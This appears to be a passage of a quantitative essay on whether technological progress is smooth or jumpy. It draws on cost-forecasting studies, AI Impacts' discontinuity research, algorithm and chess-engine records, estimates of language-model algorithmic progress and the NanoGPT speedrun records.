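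Keeping only series with statistically significant improvement could make progress look smoother than it is. In a record of 15 yearly changes, a series passes the test only if its volatility is less than about 2.9 times its drift, so a technology that improves in rare, large steps could easily fail. But the 13 discarded series include crude oil, gasoline, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which suggests the test mostly removed products that were not getting cheaper.

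Farmer and Lafond's basic model is a random walk with drift and normally distributed noise. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, extended the trend, and compared it with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

If the yearly volatility is K, the model's expected squared error after τ years is

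K²·(τ + τ²/5).

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate, and the second from error in estimating the drift from only five years of data. At a ten-year horizon, the second term is twice as large as the first. With a volatility of 0.08, which is ordinary for the chemicals in the sample, a ten-year forecast typically misses by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 1.3 if the drift were known exactly.

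The actual errors grew with the horizon roughly as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by letting a fraction θ = 0.63 of each year's shock carry over into the next year. Neighbouring years then have a correlation of 0.45, and the variance over long periods is about 1.9 times what independent years would give. The relative wobble still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of time, because years two or more apart remain uncorrelated.

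Some of this correlation probably comes from how people record costs. Many of the data points are yearly averages, and averaging a continuous random walk over each year gives neighbouring changes a correlation of 0.25, equivalent to θ = 0.27. The average θ of the individual series is close to this, at 0.25 to 0.27 depending on the weighting. However, a θ of this size is not enough to explain the size of the forecast errors, and the estimates of θ for individual series are poor because the series are so short.

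If engineers pushed costs back toward a target line, the correlation would be negative. It is positive in 35 of the 45 series with a usable estimate. Yearly averaging could hide a weak correction, but a strong one seems unlikely for most of these technologies.

### Were the shocks heavy-tailed?

Heavy-tailed noise might also have explained the excess errors. To check, Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with noise from Student's t distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom, which are also their tail indices. The heavy-tailed noise increased errors mainly at short horizons, but the real errors were also too large at long horizons. Farmer and Lafond concluded that there was little evidence of heavy tails.

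The heavy tails may have had so little effect at long horizons because Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated volatility to compare technologies. Most of a long-range error comes from the estimated drift. A large shock within the five-year window distorts that estimate, but it also raises the estimated volatility, so the ratio stays moderate.

Both simulated distributions have a finite variance, so Farmer and Lafond didn't test a tail index below 2. The growth of the errors would not distinguish the two cases very sharply anyway. With a tail index of 1.5 and a five-year window, the typical error (before dividing by the estimated volatility) grows about 12-fold from a one-year to a 20-year horizon, compared with about 9-fold when the variance is finite.

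The shape of the error distribution is somewhat better evidence. After rescaling, the pooled errors fit the model's prediction, and 16 to 21% of simulated data sets fit worse by chance alone, depending on the measure. But the predicted distribution is itself a heavy-tailed Student's t with four degrees of freedom, because volatility estimated from only five changes is so uncertain. A tail index of 3 could therefore go unnoticed. An index of 1.5 would probably be detectable among thousands of errors, although the errors overlap so much that they contain far less information than the same number of independent errors would.

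Many of the series have only 15 or 20 points, and all 53 together have about 1,000. If a technology has a breakthrough every fifty years on average, about three in four 15-year records will contain none.

### A minimum number of innovations

Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. With drift measured as the average yearly fall in log cost, Farmer and Lafond found the linear fit

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × drift.

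They did not use it to count innovations, but the compound Poisson model allows a rough calculation that goes beyond their paper. If log-gains are exponential and λ of them arrive each year on average, volatility divided by drift equals √(2/λ). Setting this to 0.76 gives

λ = 2/0.76² ≈ 3.5.

A fast-improving technology therefore fluctuates about as much as it would with 3.5 independent innovations a year, which makes measured curves noticeably rougher than the running example. Over ten years, the technology's total log-gain would typically vary by 24% of its expected value, compared with 10% for 20 innovations a year.

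The true number should be higher, because material prices, profit margins and measurement errors also add volatility to the recorded costs. If innovations cause only half of the variance, there must be at least seven a year. With normal noise and a ratio of 0.76, costs rise in about one year in eleven. New efficiency gains could not cause these increases, which suggests that there are other sources of noise.

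The calculation assumes that gains in different years are independent. If the long-run variance is 1.9 times the value estimated from yearly volatility, the minimum falls from 3.5 innovations a year to 1.8. The minimum also depends on the distribution of the gains. It would be 1.7 a year if all gains were equal, and about 95 if they were lognormal with s = 2. The volatility therefore gives an effective number of innovations, which could be far below the actual number.

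The same calculation for single technologies gives very different results.

| Technology | Points in the record | Yearly drift | Yearly volatility | Minimum number of exponential gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 8.7 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 6.6 |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

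Solar modules surely had more than one innovation a year. Their calculated minimum is so low partly because prices strayed far from the trend in the early 2000s, and the calculation wrongly counts that deviation as an effect of innovation.

If fast technologies only have more innovations than slow ones, volatility should rise with the square root of drift, but if they only have larger innovations, it should rise in proportion to drift. On a log-log plot of volatility against drift, the slope would be 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Farmer and Lafond estimate a slope of 0.72, with a standard error of 0.06.

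Taken literally, the estimate means that the number of innovations and their size matter about equally. If the number grows as drift^a and the average log-gain as drift^(1−a), volatility grows as drift^(1−a/2), so a slope of 0.72 gives a = 0.56. A technology that improves ten times as fast would then have about 3.6 times as many innovations, each with a log-gain about 2.8 times as large. With this fit, the minimum number of innovations rises from about 1.5 a year at a drift of 0.05 to about 5.3 a year at a drift of 0.5.

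I would not put much weight on the exact split. Noise from material prices adds proportionally more to the volatility of slow technologies, which lowers the slope and makes size look less important than it is. Correlated gains raise the slope, which makes size look too important.

### A search for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for abrupt progress in historical trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an update on the project, covers 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, judged by the earlier trend. Another five clearly brought between ten and a hundred years' worth, and 48 more departed from trends that were too irregular for a firm judgement.

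The main page of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example of how to measure a jump. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, a new design reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The trends are far from a random sample. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes starting from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some from readers responding to a bounty and some from an image search for graphs with abrupt rises. About a third of the trends contained a clear jump of more than a century, and AI Impacts treats that frequency as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Such jumps accounted for 14% of progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least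 one.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate also makes them much harder to find in fast-improving technologies. A 100-year jump is a factor of 2.7 in a technology that improves by 1% a year, but a factor of about 400 trillion in one that improves by 40% a year, where even a ten-year jump is a factor of 29. Nuclear weapons released about 2,250 times as much energy per unit of weight as the best earlier explosives, which had taken around a thousand years to improve fourfold. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 7,000 years. At 40% a year, the same gain would count as about 23 years.

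The project found no jumps of more than ten years of progress in particle accelerators or in the capacity of telecommunications links. Both improved quickly, so a single innovation could still have multiplied performance by a large factor without exceeding ten years of progress.

The method can also miss jumps in a trend that moves in steps. If a trend stays flat for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the elapsed years cancel the jump and the measured discontinuity is zero. In the earlier example, where only the best technique is kept and a new record comes every 25 years, a record of average size that came 25 years after the last one would not count as a discontinuity.

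Many of the metrics do not measure efficiency. The ten largest events include the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years, and the Paris Gun, a German weapon that fired shells 25 miles high. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each (including doubtful ones), compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. Efficiency curves therefore probably jump less often than the headline figures suggest.

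Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of those changes. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new ceramic appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking, but it fits the idea that radical innovations make a series of further ones possible.

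### Narrow fields and broad ones

How smooth a record looks also depends on how much of a field it covers. A cost series for all transistors combines the work of many firms on many parts of the manufacturing process, while a record for one computational problem may contain only a handful of innovations.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem exactly, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. Nearly half made little or no progress, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. These algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, whereas computer hardware improved smoothly.

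One of the algorithm families finds which stretch of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, needed a number of operations proportional to n³ for a list of length n. Within two years, two more algorithms reduced this to n² and then to n·log n, and in 1982 a fourth reduced it to n. For a list of a million numbers, the three improvements cut the number of operations by factors of about 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20. The first improvement accounts for half of the total gain on a log scale, and the curve has been flat since 1982.

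These factors depend on the size of the problem. For a list of a thousand numbers, the same three steps improve performance by factors of about 1,000, 100 and 10. In another family, which finds the nearest neighbour of a point, the improvement is a factor of 15 with a hundred data points and about four million with a hundred million. The log-gain of such an innovation is therefore defined only for a given problem size.

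Sherry and Thompson's method makes progress look more step-like than it was. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of operations grew more slowly with problem size. They would not have counted one that halved the running time for every problem size, saved memory, or spread the work over several processors. The large steps are real, but the flat stretches may include many smaller gains that the method missed.

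Combining the families would smooth the record if their gains were similar in size, but they are not. With exponentially distributed log-gains, the relative wobble would be 118% for a family with 1.44 expected improvements and 11% for all 113 families together, with 163 improvements. The 14% of families with the fastest progress mostly went from exponential-time algorithms to much faster ones, and they would probably account for most of the average log-gain across families. Weighting families by use would give a different and perhaps smoother curve, since nobody ran the slowest algorithms on large problems.

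A single computer program can show the same contrast in much finer detail. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, followed the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They started from its Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. To turn a rating gain ΔE into an efficiency factor, they used

efficiency factor = e^(ΔE/143),

so about 99 Elo points are worth a doubling of computing power. Efficiency rose by about 55% a year, with small fluctuations and one conspicuous jump in 2020.

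The jump came from a new way to judge positions. Stockfish had relied on chess concepts that experts wrote by hand, but the new version could instead use a small neural network trained on millions of positions, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that version 12, the first major release with the network, was about 130 Elo points stronger than version 11. By the formula, that is a factor of about 2.5, though some of the gain may come from other changes between the two versions.

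Stockfish gained an average of about 80 points a year over the five years up to version 14, according to its developers' announcement of that version. At that rate, the step to version 12 equals about 1.6 years of normal progress. It accounts for a third of the log-gain over those five years and less than a fifth over the whole record from 2013 to 2024.

This step would hardly stand out in a search for jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. A four-year jump in 2008 stood out because the rest of the record was so regular. The record ends before Stockfish adopted the network, but a gain of 1.6 years would not have changed the result.

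Averaging over many programs hides steps only to the extent that they happen at different times. Suppose an index averages the log efficiency of ten chess programs, and one of them makes a 2.5-fold gain. The index rises by only about 9.5%, which is a little over two months of progress at Stockfish's usual pace. But if the other nine adopt the method in the same year and make the same gain, the index rises 2.5-fold. This could realistically happen, since the method spread to Stockfish from programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess.

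A broad record that tracks the best technology, rather than an average, can jump even when every narrow record is smooth. Grace describes how aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range after 1903, while ocean liners also improved gradually. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped because aeroplanes had improved for years before they had enough range to cross, and the record did not include that improvement.

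Stockfish also shows how much an estimated tail index can depend on one event. Erdil and colleagues modelled its progress with stable distributions, fitting them to the first 80% of the data and testing them on the rest. They chose that cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. When they left the jump out, the estimated index was close to 2, the value for a normal distribution, and the fitted model accounted poorly for the jump that followed.

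## How concentrated the gains in language-model training have been

Language-model training is one of the few technologies for which researchers have estimated both the efficiency curve and the sizes of the innovations behind it. They estimated the curve first, and it looked very smooth, partly because of their method.

### A straight line by assumption

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they recorded the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), the number of parameters N (the adjustable values in the network) and the amount of training data D. They then fitted an equation of the form

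L = A/(N·e^(gt))^a + B/(D·e^(ht))^b,

where t is the publication date in years. In this equation, better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra data, whose effective amounts grow at the constant rates g and h.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to the growth in efficiency. By this estimate, the compute needed for a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The figure of 22,000 comes from extending a similar trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, since their data show no gain of even 10,000-fold. The confidence interval alone implies a gain of anywhere from 190-fold to 17 million-fold over nine years.

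Because g and h are constants, the fitted line is straight whatever the data, which determine only its slope. If efficiency had jumped tenfold halfway through an evenly sampled ten-year record and otherwise stayed flat, a simple regression on time would show steady growth of 41% a year. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, while the other cut-offs made little difference. But there is little data from before 2017, and the test could easily miss moderate changes.

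The slope may also be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the regression underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much progress to the passage of time. If they use more, it makes progress look too slow. Experiments with fixed algorithms put the exponent b at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' regression gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the regression overstates the rate about ninefold. At one-ninth the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would be only about threefold.

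That correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove. This omission makes the loss look less sensitive to both data and time, in the same proportion, and the rate of progress depends only on the ratio of the two sensitivities. Some of the difference between 0.37 and 0.04 may therefore not affect the rate. Ho and colleagues found that including the missing term hardly changed their doubling time.

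Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared three periods instead of assuming a constant rate. Across 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, shared algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by a factor of 7.5, halving it about every seven months, which is close to the earlier estimate. But even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, a difference equal to about three years of shared progress. For the best models, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because this is a regression on models that developers chose to build.

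### Measuring the changes one at a time

Regressions like these can't reliably credit progress to particular innovations, so Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how many times as much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. That ratio is the compute-equivalent gain of the modern component.

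Most of the gains were below 1.5. A newer activation function (the step that makes each layer nonlinear) gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way to encode word positions gave 1.44. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. The largest gains came from normalising the numbers before each layer's main computation instead of after it (1.87) and from a better rule for updating the parameters (1.67).

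Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from changes made after the transformer. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55-fold, but their measured combined gain was only 1.33-fold. Dividing out the gains from these later changes leaves about a sixfold gain for the transformer itself in both the prediction and the measurement.

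Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts are designed for a modern engine. Similarly, removing one component from a modern transformer may do more damage than its absence did in earlier models. The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7.

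The modern and 2017-style transformers improved at almost the same rate as training compute increased, so the changes between them seem to help about equally at every scale. The gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer was scale-dependent, meaning that its size changed with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at sizes from 1.6 million parameters up to 20–30 million. After they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9, the LSTM's loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) and the modern transformer's as C^(−0.093). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At 2017 levels of compute, the factor is about 77.

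The other scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Researchers first followed the 2020 Kaplan rule, which favoured larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from a formula instead of measuring it. The formula gives a factor of about 1.2 for a training run of 10^20 operations, 3.7 for 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 for 10^24. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

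To estimate total progress, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the transformer contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla rebalancing 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The last figure includes a factor of 2, taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Multiplying the three factors gives the total of about 3,360. The transformer accounts for 72% of the log-gain, the rebalancing for 16% and the rest for 12%.

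### How one innovation can draw a straight line

Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers once, make no further improvements, and use more compute every year. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, matching a transformer trained with compute C takes an LSTM more compute by a factor of

k·C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k·C^0.39,

where k is a constant. Every tenfold increase in compute raises the transformer's gain by a factor of about 2.4. Taking logarithms,

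ln(gain) = ln k + 0.39·ln C(t).

If compute grows at a constant percentage rate, ln C(t) rises in a straight line, and so does the logarithm of the gain. The curve is smooth because spending on compute rose smoothly, even though there was only one innovation.

The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the gain over the LSTM would grow by 73% a year with these exponents, or 59% with those of the 2017-style transformer. Gundlach and colleagues report 63% for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. When they compared the same models with ordinary transformers instead of LSTMs, the gain stayed twofold from year to year. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency therefore depends on the baseline.

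Byrnes (2026) concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. That seems right as a claim about how quickly researchers found new ideas. Ho and colleagues' main equation uses the same exponents for every type of network, so the transformer's growing advantage can appear in it only as an effect of time. Equations they tried with varying exponents fitted about as well, so their data could hardly distinguish a steady stream of innovations from a single one whose benefit grows with scale. This may also be why they credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, or 20% of the total log-gain.

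*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a model in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Measured efficiency is capability divided by compute, or min(A, T). As long as A exceeds T, measured efficiency equals T, so the efficiency curve matches the compute curve exactly and doesn't show when the algorithms arrived or how much they differed in size.

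### How firm the 72% is

The largest experiments used roughly 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the losses at 10^16 operations to their measured values, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but many of the resulting curves would contradict the experiments.

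The total has also changed between versions of the work. Gundlach and colleagues reported 6,930 in a conference abstract and 21,400, at 2025 levels of compute, in an earlier version. The combined share of the two scale-dependent changes has varied less. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the work, put it at 91% in a summary of the first version, and it is 88% in the latest version.

The transformer's share depends much less on these choices than the total does. The table recalculates it under different assumptions, each changed separately.

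| Assumption | Total gain | Transformer's share of log-gain |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3,360 | 72% |
| Exponent difference 25% smaller | 485 | 64% |
| Exponent difference 25% larger | 35,860 | 78% |
| Threefold gain from data and 1.68-fold from tokenizers added | 16,900 | 60% |
| Mixture-of-experts gain of 7 instead of 2 | 11,800 | 63% |
| Other innovations explain the whole gap to 22,000 | 22,000 | 59% |

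The data row uses rough estimates from the literature because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into pieces for the model. The mixture-of-experts row follows an objection in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10^20, with the gain growing with compute in both. If these findings hold, the transformer's share is lower, but the share of all scale-dependent changes rises to about 97%.

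Applying the data, tokenizer and mixture-of-experts changes together lowers the transformer's share to 53%. It falls below half, to 43%, only if the exponent difference is also 25% smaller.

The unexplained 6.5-fold gap between the reconstruction's 3,360-fold gain and Ho and colleagues' extrapolation of 22,000-fold is weak evidence in either direction. The two figures cover different periods, because the reconstruction starts in 2012 and the extrapolation in 2014. Eleven years at Ho and colleagues' 8.4-month halving time would give about 54,000-fold and widen the gap to 16-fold, but both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the trend.

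The LSTM baseline raises a more serious doubt. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the difference. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded later LSTM variants. Without the transformer, developers in 2023 would probably have used something better than a 2012-style LSTM, and the transformer's gain over that alternative would be smaller than 352. However, the experiments may also understate the gain, because they used passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer passages.

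Byrnes adds that methods for handling long texts should account for some of Ho and colleagues' trend, although the reconstruction omits them. Byrnes guesses that gains in the core learning algorithm amount to the transformer plus perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018.

The answer also depends on the measure of performance. Byrnes considers nanochat, which matched the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes roughly estimates that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering optimisations 2.5 and better data 8. Data would then account for 45% of the non-hardware log-gain. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' list.

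### Why this does not give a tail index

One gain's 72% share of the total is only weak evidence for a very low tail index, even though the largest gain's average share is 63% at α = 0.5. It comes from a single history with a handful of gains, and its interpretation depends on how we count them. If the log-gains were exponentially distributed, the largest of seven would have a share of at least 72% in about one in 300 histories. If we count only three gains (the transformer, the rebalancing and everything else), that would happen in almost one in four. A lognormal with s = 2 would easily produce such a share even with seven gains. The seven are also not a random sample, because researchers chose changes they already knew to be important.

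Scale-dependent gains also do not fit the compound Poisson model, in which an innovation adds a fixed log-gain when it arrives. The transformer's log-gain was about 4.3 at 2017 levels of compute and 5.9 at 2023 levels. Part of each later year's progress therefore comes from the transformer, so the yearly gains are not independent, however many years of data there are.

Compute may also affect when innovations arrive. Forethought compares scale-dependent improvements to draws from pools that open as compute grows, because some methods show little advantage in small experiments. Chinchilla rebalancing fits this description. Byrnes notes that it made little difference until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it fairly soon afterwards. If compute determines both the size and the timing of gains, a fitted tail index would partly reflect the history of compute spending.

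### The NanoGPT speed records

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a much more complete list of gains, although for a narrower problem. It is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips, with fixed data and a fixed target loss. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) lists 41 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.345 minutes in October 2025. The log-gain of each record is the logarithm of the old time divided by the new one. (New timing rules and software raised the time of record 21 from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes, so the calculation of later gains starts from 3.014.)

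The 40 improvements have a total log-gain of 2.98, or a factor of about 20.

| Record | Main changes | Minutes before and after | Log-gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New activation function, normalisation and two other changes | 22.3 → 15.2 | 0.383 | 13% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 0.360 | 12% |
| 12 | Faster attention method with longer context | 7.2 → 5.03 | 0.359 | 12% |
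| 9 | Extra connections between layers and two other changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 0.275 | 9% |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimiser | 31.4 → 24.9 | 0.232 | 8% |
| Other 15 up to record 21 | Various | | 1.121 | 38% |
| 22 to 41 | Various | | 0.251 | 8% |

The gains are only moderately unequal by two measures. The largest record accounts for 13% of the total, close to the average of 11% for the largest of 40 exponentially distributed gains. The ratio E[X²]/m² is 2.9, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution and 2.7 for a lognormal with s = 1.

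Much of that inequality comes from a decline in gains over time. The average log-gain was 0.137 for the first 20 improvements and 0.013 for the next 20. Within each group, the ratio is 1.6 to 1.7, lower than for an exponential distribution. The decline then seems to have stopped. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records up to March 2026, with a best time of 1.43 minutes. The last 36 records had an average log-gain of 0.014.

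Some records combined several innovations, with four changes in record 5 and five in record 20. Splitting record 5 into four equal parts hardly changes the largest share, because records 2 and 12 are almost as large. Some ideas also span several records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits a changing attention window with saving about four seconds over four separate submissions. Records 3, 4 and 6, which introduced or improved Muon, together supply 16% of the total log-gain. Grouping records by idea therefore makes progress look somewhat more concentrated, but still far less so than in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

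The competition could hardly have produced a gain like the transformer's. It started from a transformer, and contestants work at one small scale, where gains that increase with scale cannot reach their full size. The dates of its records are also a poor guide to when innovations occur. METR found that most of the first 20 records imported or adapted existing methods, so part of the early speed-up was catching up with published research.

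Gundlach's own analysis of the records, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, therefore spreads the gains over 2019 to 2026, at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen 6.8-fold between 2019 and 2023, whereas the ablation and scaling experiments predict only 2.85-fold. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only in this competition, but the experiments probably also missed some innovations. If missed innovations explain the entire 2.4-fold difference, and the same factor applies at large scale, the transformer's share would fall from 72% to 65%.

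## What a smooth record rules out and what it leaves open

Anyone can look up the NanoGPT speedrun's gains one by one. For most technologies, we have only the curve and must infer any large innovations from it. A smooth curve is fairly good evidence against frequent large jumps but poor evidence against rare ones.

### The rate of jumps nobody has seen

Suppose large jumps arrive at random, at a constant rate of r a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT = ln 20, or about 3. After T years without a jump, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

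r ≈ 3/T.

Ten smooth years are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 jumps a year, or three a decade. After fifty smooth years the limit is 0.06 a year, or one jump every 17 years.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If n operations have passed without one, and n is above 30, the risk per operation could still be as high as 3/n. Dividing a ten-year record into 120 months gives a limit of 3/120 a month, which is again 0.3 a year.

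An upper limit is a bad forecast, though. After a decade without a jump, someone who used 0.3 a year as the actual rate would expect a jump in the next decade with 95% probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire in this way when used in further calculations. It recommends averaging over all possible rates, taking prior knowledge into account.

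The result then depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If every rate is equally plausible at first, ten smooth years leave a 50% chance of at least one jump in the next ten. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no prior information, gives 29%. Someone who has studied similar technologies and expects about one jump a century, with an exponential distribution for the uncertain rate, would put the chance at 9% before the ten smooth years and 8% after them. With a record this short, the answer comes almost entirely from what people know about other technologies.

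Pooling records helps if the jumps are independent. Fifty technologies with 20 smooth years each would lower the limit on each technology's jump rate to 3/1,000 a year, or about one jump every 330 years. Curves that share a cause add much less. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr proposes as a starting point that AI capabilities in different domains improve at similar rates, even where their current levels are far apart, and cites colleagues' measurements that roughly agree. Similar slopes suggest a shared driver, such as growing compute. If so, ten smooth benchmarks provide little more evidence against jumps in that driver than one does.

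### Two models of one smooth record

The limit 3/T treats jumps as a separate kind of event. In the compound Poisson model, jumps come from the same distribution as the other innovations, which raises the question of how well a smooth record distinguishes a thin-tailed distribution from a heavy-tailed one.

In the running example, with 20 innovations a year and a mean log-gain of 0.05, the log-gains are exponential in one model and Pareto with α = 1.5 in the other. The smallest possible log-gain in the Pareto model is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Both models predict the same average slope.

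A threefold gain has a log-gain of 1.10. Under the Pareto model, an innovation is at least that large with probability (0.017/1.10)^1.5, or about 0.0019, so such a gain occurs on average once every 27 years. Under the exponential model, the probability is e^(−1.10/0.05), or one in 3.5 billion, so such a gain occurs on average once every 170 million years or so.

Suppose eleven years pass without a threefold gain. The probability of this is practically 100% under the exponential model and e^(−0.41), or about 66%, under the Pareto model. The record therefore favours the exponential model by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would still give the Pareto model a 40% chance.

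The models differ far more in their forecasts. The Pareto model gives a 12% chance of at least one tenfold gain in the next decade, and the exponential model gives practically none. If the two models start at even odds, the eleven-year smooth record lowers the overall chance of a tenfold gain in a decade from 5.8% to 4.6%, or by about a fifth.

A single threefold gain in those eleven years would have favoured the Pareto model by about five million to one. Under these two models, such a jump is very strong evidence, whereas smooth years are only weak evidence. In practice, a gain that large would also make people consider other distributions, such as a lognormal.

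The table shows the same calculation for other tail indices, with the mean log-gain and the number of innovations unchanged. It lists the odds in favour of the exponential model when the record contains no threefold gain.

| Tail index α | Threefold gains per century | Odds after 11 years | Odds after 50 years | Chance of a tenfold gain in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.7 | 1.9 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 21% |
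| 1.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 | 0.06% |

The record would have to stay free of threefold gains for 80 years to reach odds of 20 to 1 against α = 1.5, and for almost 300 years to reach the same odds against α = 2. Hardly any technology has kept the same innovation process for that long.

Measurement frequency also matters, because infrequent observations combine a jump with years of ordinary progress, making it harder to detect. In the next table, "smooth" means that no change in a ten-year record exceeded a threshold set so that the exponential model passes about 95% of the time. The last three rows are approximate.

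| Observations | Largest log change in a smooth record | Chance under exponential | Chance under Pareto, α = 1.5 | Odds for exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each innovation | 0.41 | 94% | 19% | 5 to 1 |
| Monthly | 0.65 | 96% | 37% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Yearly | 2.0 | 96% | 66% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Every five years | 6.6 | 97% | 83% | 1.2 to 1 |

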